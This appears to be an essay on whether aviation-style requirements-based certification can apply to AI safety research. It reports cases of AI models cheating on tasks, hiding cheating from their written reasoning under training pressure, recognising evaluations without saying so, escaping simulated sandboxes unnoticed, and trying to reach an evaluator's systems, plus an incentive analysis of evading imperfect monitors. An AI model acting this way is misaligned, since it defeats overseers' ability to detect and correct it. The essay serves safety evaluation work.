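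AI developers have started to build the missing safety process. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes threat models for loss of control and states the scope of the assessment and its key assumptions. A threat model describes how harm could occur, so it can partly serve as a hazard assessment, and researchers can derive requirements from it.

It is harder to establish whether those requirements are adequate. Aircraft engineers have a list of the aircraft's functions and understand the physics of spoilers that deploy in flight. For AI, Bowkis and colleagues argue that the range of strategies open to a misaligned model grows as models become more capable. A threat model for the next system would have to include things that no system has yet done. An assessor can certify that a result is correct relative to a particular threat model, but somebody still has to judge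 whether the threat model is adequate, which testing cannot settle.

### Conceptual arguments have no agreed expected result

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a fixed measure improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on tasks |
| Normal science | They ask whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results, or whether the mathematics is right | Testing whether a weak supervisor can bring out a strong model's abilities |
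| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Threat models, definitions of agency, overall safety strategies |

Requirements-based tests suit the first row and much of the second. Whether work belongs in the third row depends on the methods available for checking it, not on its difficulty. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its predictions and mathematics.

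A tester knows that the spoiler command should be ON at 73 knots if the spoilers are armed, but nobody has a known answer against which to check the claim that training a model on short tasks will not give it long-term goals. Thoughtful people disagree about such claims, and may still disagree after more thought. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating this kind of work, judging by how long disagreements last in philosophy and in forecasts of the distant future.

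He is still cautiously optimistic, because he thinks empirical research can come first and then help with the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities, who cannot judge string theory well themselves, can reproduce those results with the system's help. Or one AI could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, in front of a judge who starts out ignorant. A method that keeps working on questions with known answers deserves some trust on other questions. Some conceptual questions also become testable later, as happened with earlier speculation about models that deceive their trainers.

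His critics doubt that this is enough. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that companies can ultimately measure AI capabilities by things like revenue, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. The commenter added that a failed attempt to improve capabilities leaves everyone free to try again. On this view, alignment research may be harder to automate, however much effort goes into it.

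Bowkis and colleagues object to debate and similar methods themselves, which break a hard question into easier ones and assume that a person can judge each one. One of those questions might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next large model, and experts could disagree about that almost as much as about the original question.

Carlsmith's plan puts the research in a sensible order, but it does not supply an expected result today. Evidence that debate works on string theory comes from questions that specialists can answer. Relying on that evidence for questions that no specialist can answer is rather like relying on the water-detecting camera on a runway covered in melting snow, when all its training photographs showed dry or rainy runways. For now, a company could reasonably certify that a conceptual argument states its premises and answers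 the best-known objections, but not that its conclusion is true. Of the six difficulties, this one limits aviation's method the most.

### Coverage needs a written list

Coverage analysis found the leftover bench switch in the spoiler controller because a tool can list every line of a program, and no test had run line 8. It cannot find a hypothesis that nobody has written down. Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive answers and its builders conclude that it detects deception. If the deceptive answers were also longer than the honest ones, the detector might be detecting length. The project's trace table would have no empty cell to reveal the missing test, because nobody had thought to list length as a possible explanation.

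One way to make a list comes from research on aircraft safety. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, treat any piece of evidence as one premise in an argument and then look for the premises that people have left out. Their example is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window:

1. Someone concludes from the rock that a rock broke the window.
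2. They imagine a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts that the rock is there but denies the conclusion.
3. They ask what that opponent might believe. Perhaps the rock was already on the floor, or perhaps something else nearby hit the glass.
4. They add the opposite of each such belief to the argument as a premise, provided they actually hold it.

A sceptic might attribute a deception detector's results to differences in answer length, to prompts that gave the deceptive cases away, or to the detector having learned to recognise certain topics. If the builders list eight such explanations and have ruled out six, they have a rough coverage figure and know which two to test next.

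A coverage figure for rival explanations means less than one for code. A tool can list every line of a program, but nobody can list every rival explanation, so eight out of eight would show only that the team had dealt with everything its critics thought of. The difference is smaller than it first looks, though, because structural coverage has a similar limit. It cannot reveal code that is missing because nobody wrote the requirement.

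### A flawed result may show no failure until it matters

Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that industries first learned to assure safety by investigating accidents and adopting practices to stop them from happening again. He considers this effective when people apply it diligently, but it does nothing to help them anticipate new kinds of failure.

Science often corrects itself in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, the supposed medium for light, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to abandon it. That mistake did little harm before it was corrected, but a mistaken conclusion that an advanced AI is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone found the error.

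The lack of visible failures can also be misleading. Suppose 20% of certified safety results are wrong, and a wrong result has a 90% chance of causing a visible failure within a year. A result that survives the year without one then has only about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the chance of a visible failure is 5% instead, a surviving result still has about a 19% chance of being wrong, barely less than the original 20%.

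Researchers can create failures on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. The share that the second team misses directly measures how well the checks work, so researchers don't have to wait for a real failure.

Real incidents help too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Investigators can learn as much from an event like this as from an airliner that pitches down and recovers.

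Neither planted errors nor recorded incidents can fully replace the lessons of aviation's history. People plant the kinds of error they can imagine, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some errors unlike human mistakes. The incidents come only from models that somebody caught. Airliner designs change slowly, so a lesson from one usually still applies to the next, but an AI model may be obsolete before investigators finish their work.

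### Systems that adapt to their tests

The spoiler program behaves the same on a test rig as in the air unless someone has written a line such as `if (bench_mode)`, which a reviewer can find. A trained model can learn to behave differently when it detects a test, without any such line for a reviewer to find.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses why training might produce such behaviour. An agent earns reward for completing its task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose the agent earns 6 points on average when it respects the rule. When it breaks the rule, it earns 9.5 points, minus 10 points each time the monitor notices.

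- If the monitor notices 20% of violations, breaking the rule earns 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 points, and training favours it.
- If the monitor notices 40%, breaking the rule earns 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 points, and training favours respecting it.

A better monitor helps, but training also rewards any behaviour that makes violations harder to notice. Baum adds that separate training in good conduct may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one. This argument about incentives shows what training can favour, but not how often it happens.

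Google has measured a related effect. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, it analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
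| Signs of cheating in its solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating that it did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. Anyone judging the model under pressure by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while its cheating got worse.

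Models that behave differently under observation create the same problem for testers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

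A model's reasoning may not reveal that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Training can also increase evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a long training run in which this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

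The best reply is that most products of research, such as a frozen script, a dataset or a Lean proof, do not adapt to being checked. The difficulty affects the AI system while it does the research, and any study of a model's behaviour. In the first case, the company can keep the final test out of the system's reach, as it did with the detector.

For the second, evaluators can look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it in its output. With that access, evaluators could alter the model's internal activity during a test and see whether its behaviour changes. This could expose some conditional behaviour, but only if they find the right activity to alter.

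Human developers also adapt to their tests, for instance by splitting up decisions in the code to make MC/DC easier to achieve. Aviation handles this by having other people review the work, but it has no established way to certify a product that might itself be responding to the examiner.

### Arguments in place of complete requirements

An assurance case does not need a complete set of requirements in advance, because its author argues directly from the evidence to a claim such as safety. Rushby wants the argument written out mainly because a good safety record becomes less relevant when the system or the methods are new.

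For the detector, the top claim might be that the company can rely on it when deciding whether to release a particular model. That claim would depend on three others: that the definition of deception covers the lies that matter, that the detector met the limits set for it in the tests, and that the new model is similar enough to the models tested. Requirements-based testing can support the second claim very well. Writing out the other two shows reviewers how much still depends on judgement. Rushby admits that there is no generally agreed method for assessing arguments like this, where the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

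The FAA and NASA have explored a middle course called the Overarching Properties. In place of DO-178C's long list of objectives, a developer would argue that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description specifies in foreseeable conditions.
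- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C contributed to the first draft. They wrote in 2018 that, if the work succeeded, the properties would form the basis of an optional route to approval.

Correctness and innocuity carry over to research fairly easily. A reviewer checking innocuity might ask whether an undocumented data-filtering step changed the result. Intent is much harder, because someone would have to show that the detector's definition of deception is complete. The Overarching Properties make the need for that work explicit, but they don't make the work easier.

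AI developers now make similar arguments, often called safety cases, about whole models. One kind argues that a model that fails simple tests of stealth probably cannot do serious harm by secretly working against its developer, whatever its goals are. This argument avoids many conceptual questions, but it can quickly become outdated. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without alerting the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safety protections switched off but still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening faster than the team had expected.

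Once a model is capable enough to do harm, its developer has to argue that it won't try to, which usually means combining many results. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all mislead if it were wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues mention networks of conditional probabilities as a way to record such dependencies, but a network can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

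### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case know the conclusion they want before they begin, so they may look for support and overlook problems. Reviewers reading a well-organised argument may do the same. Rushby names confirmation bias as the main weakness of human judgement that reviews of these cases have to counter. McCardel and colleagues find a similar risk in the word "evidence", because calling something evidence for a claim already suggests that it is true and supports the claim.

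Experiments that measure how often assurance cases mislead people are hard to find, so the strongest evidence comes from an accident. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case should have dealt with the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this.

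One accident shows that the problem is real, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is. An engineer working under DO-178C can also interpret an ambiguous result too favorably, but that engineer did not choose the objectives. The author of an assurance case largely decides which questions to address in it.

AI-written cases may be more exposed to this bias. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. A company could ask a second team to use the same data to write the best case that the model is dangerous. It could also make the first team state in advance which results would lead it to withdraw its claim. Both measures are practical versions of McCardel and colleagues' imaginary opponent, though a second team with the same background may overlook the same things.

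### A test of readiness

Six questions can help a company decide whether a piece of research is ready for requirements-based certification:

1. Can someone write down what would count as failure before seeing the results?
2. Would two qualified people, working separately, agree on whether a given result passes?
3. Has someone outside the project confirmed that the claim is the one the decision depends on?
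4. Have the researchers and at least one critic listed the conditions and rival explanations to test?
5. Is the item under test fixed, and unable to recognise or influence the test?
6. Could planted errors or another check expose a wrong result before anyone depends on it?

A "no" to question 1 or 2 means the research is not ready, because there is nothing definite to test. A "no" to any of the others means the company should do the missing work or narrow the claim. The company can easily try out question 2 before any real results exist by giving both people 20 invented results and comparing their verdicts.

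| Question | Program that calculates a monitor's miss rate | Study of a training method | Argument about a future model's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure defined | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Judges agree | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Right claim | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Alternatives listed | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 5. Cannot adapt | Yes | No | Partly |
| 6. Errors would show | Yes | Partly | No |

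The program in the first case reads labelled records of attacks and counts how many a monitor missed. A tester can check it on small sets of records with known answers, including blank and duplicate entries. The team that runs the monitor has confirmed that it needs this count. The program is ready even if an AI system wrote all of it.

The training study is borderline. An AI system reports that a new method halves the rate at which a model hides its own mistakes. The pass mark is clear and people can agree on what counts as hiding a mistake. But the model may recognise the tests, and the method could have taught it to be honest only when it suspects it is being tested. The company could certify that the rate halved for one version of the model on a sealed set of tests. Before certifying anything about ordinary use, it would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or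 evidence from the model's internals that suspecting a test does not change the result.

The third case is a long argument, also by an AI system, that the next model will not develop goals of its own. Two experts read it and disagree, and neither can name an observation that would settle their disagreement before the model exists, so the argument fails the test however good it is. The company can still take out the argument's empirical premises, such as a claim that current models drop a goal when their instructions change, and put each through the six questions separately. The step from those premises to the conclusion belongs in an assurance case, with a second team paid to attack it.
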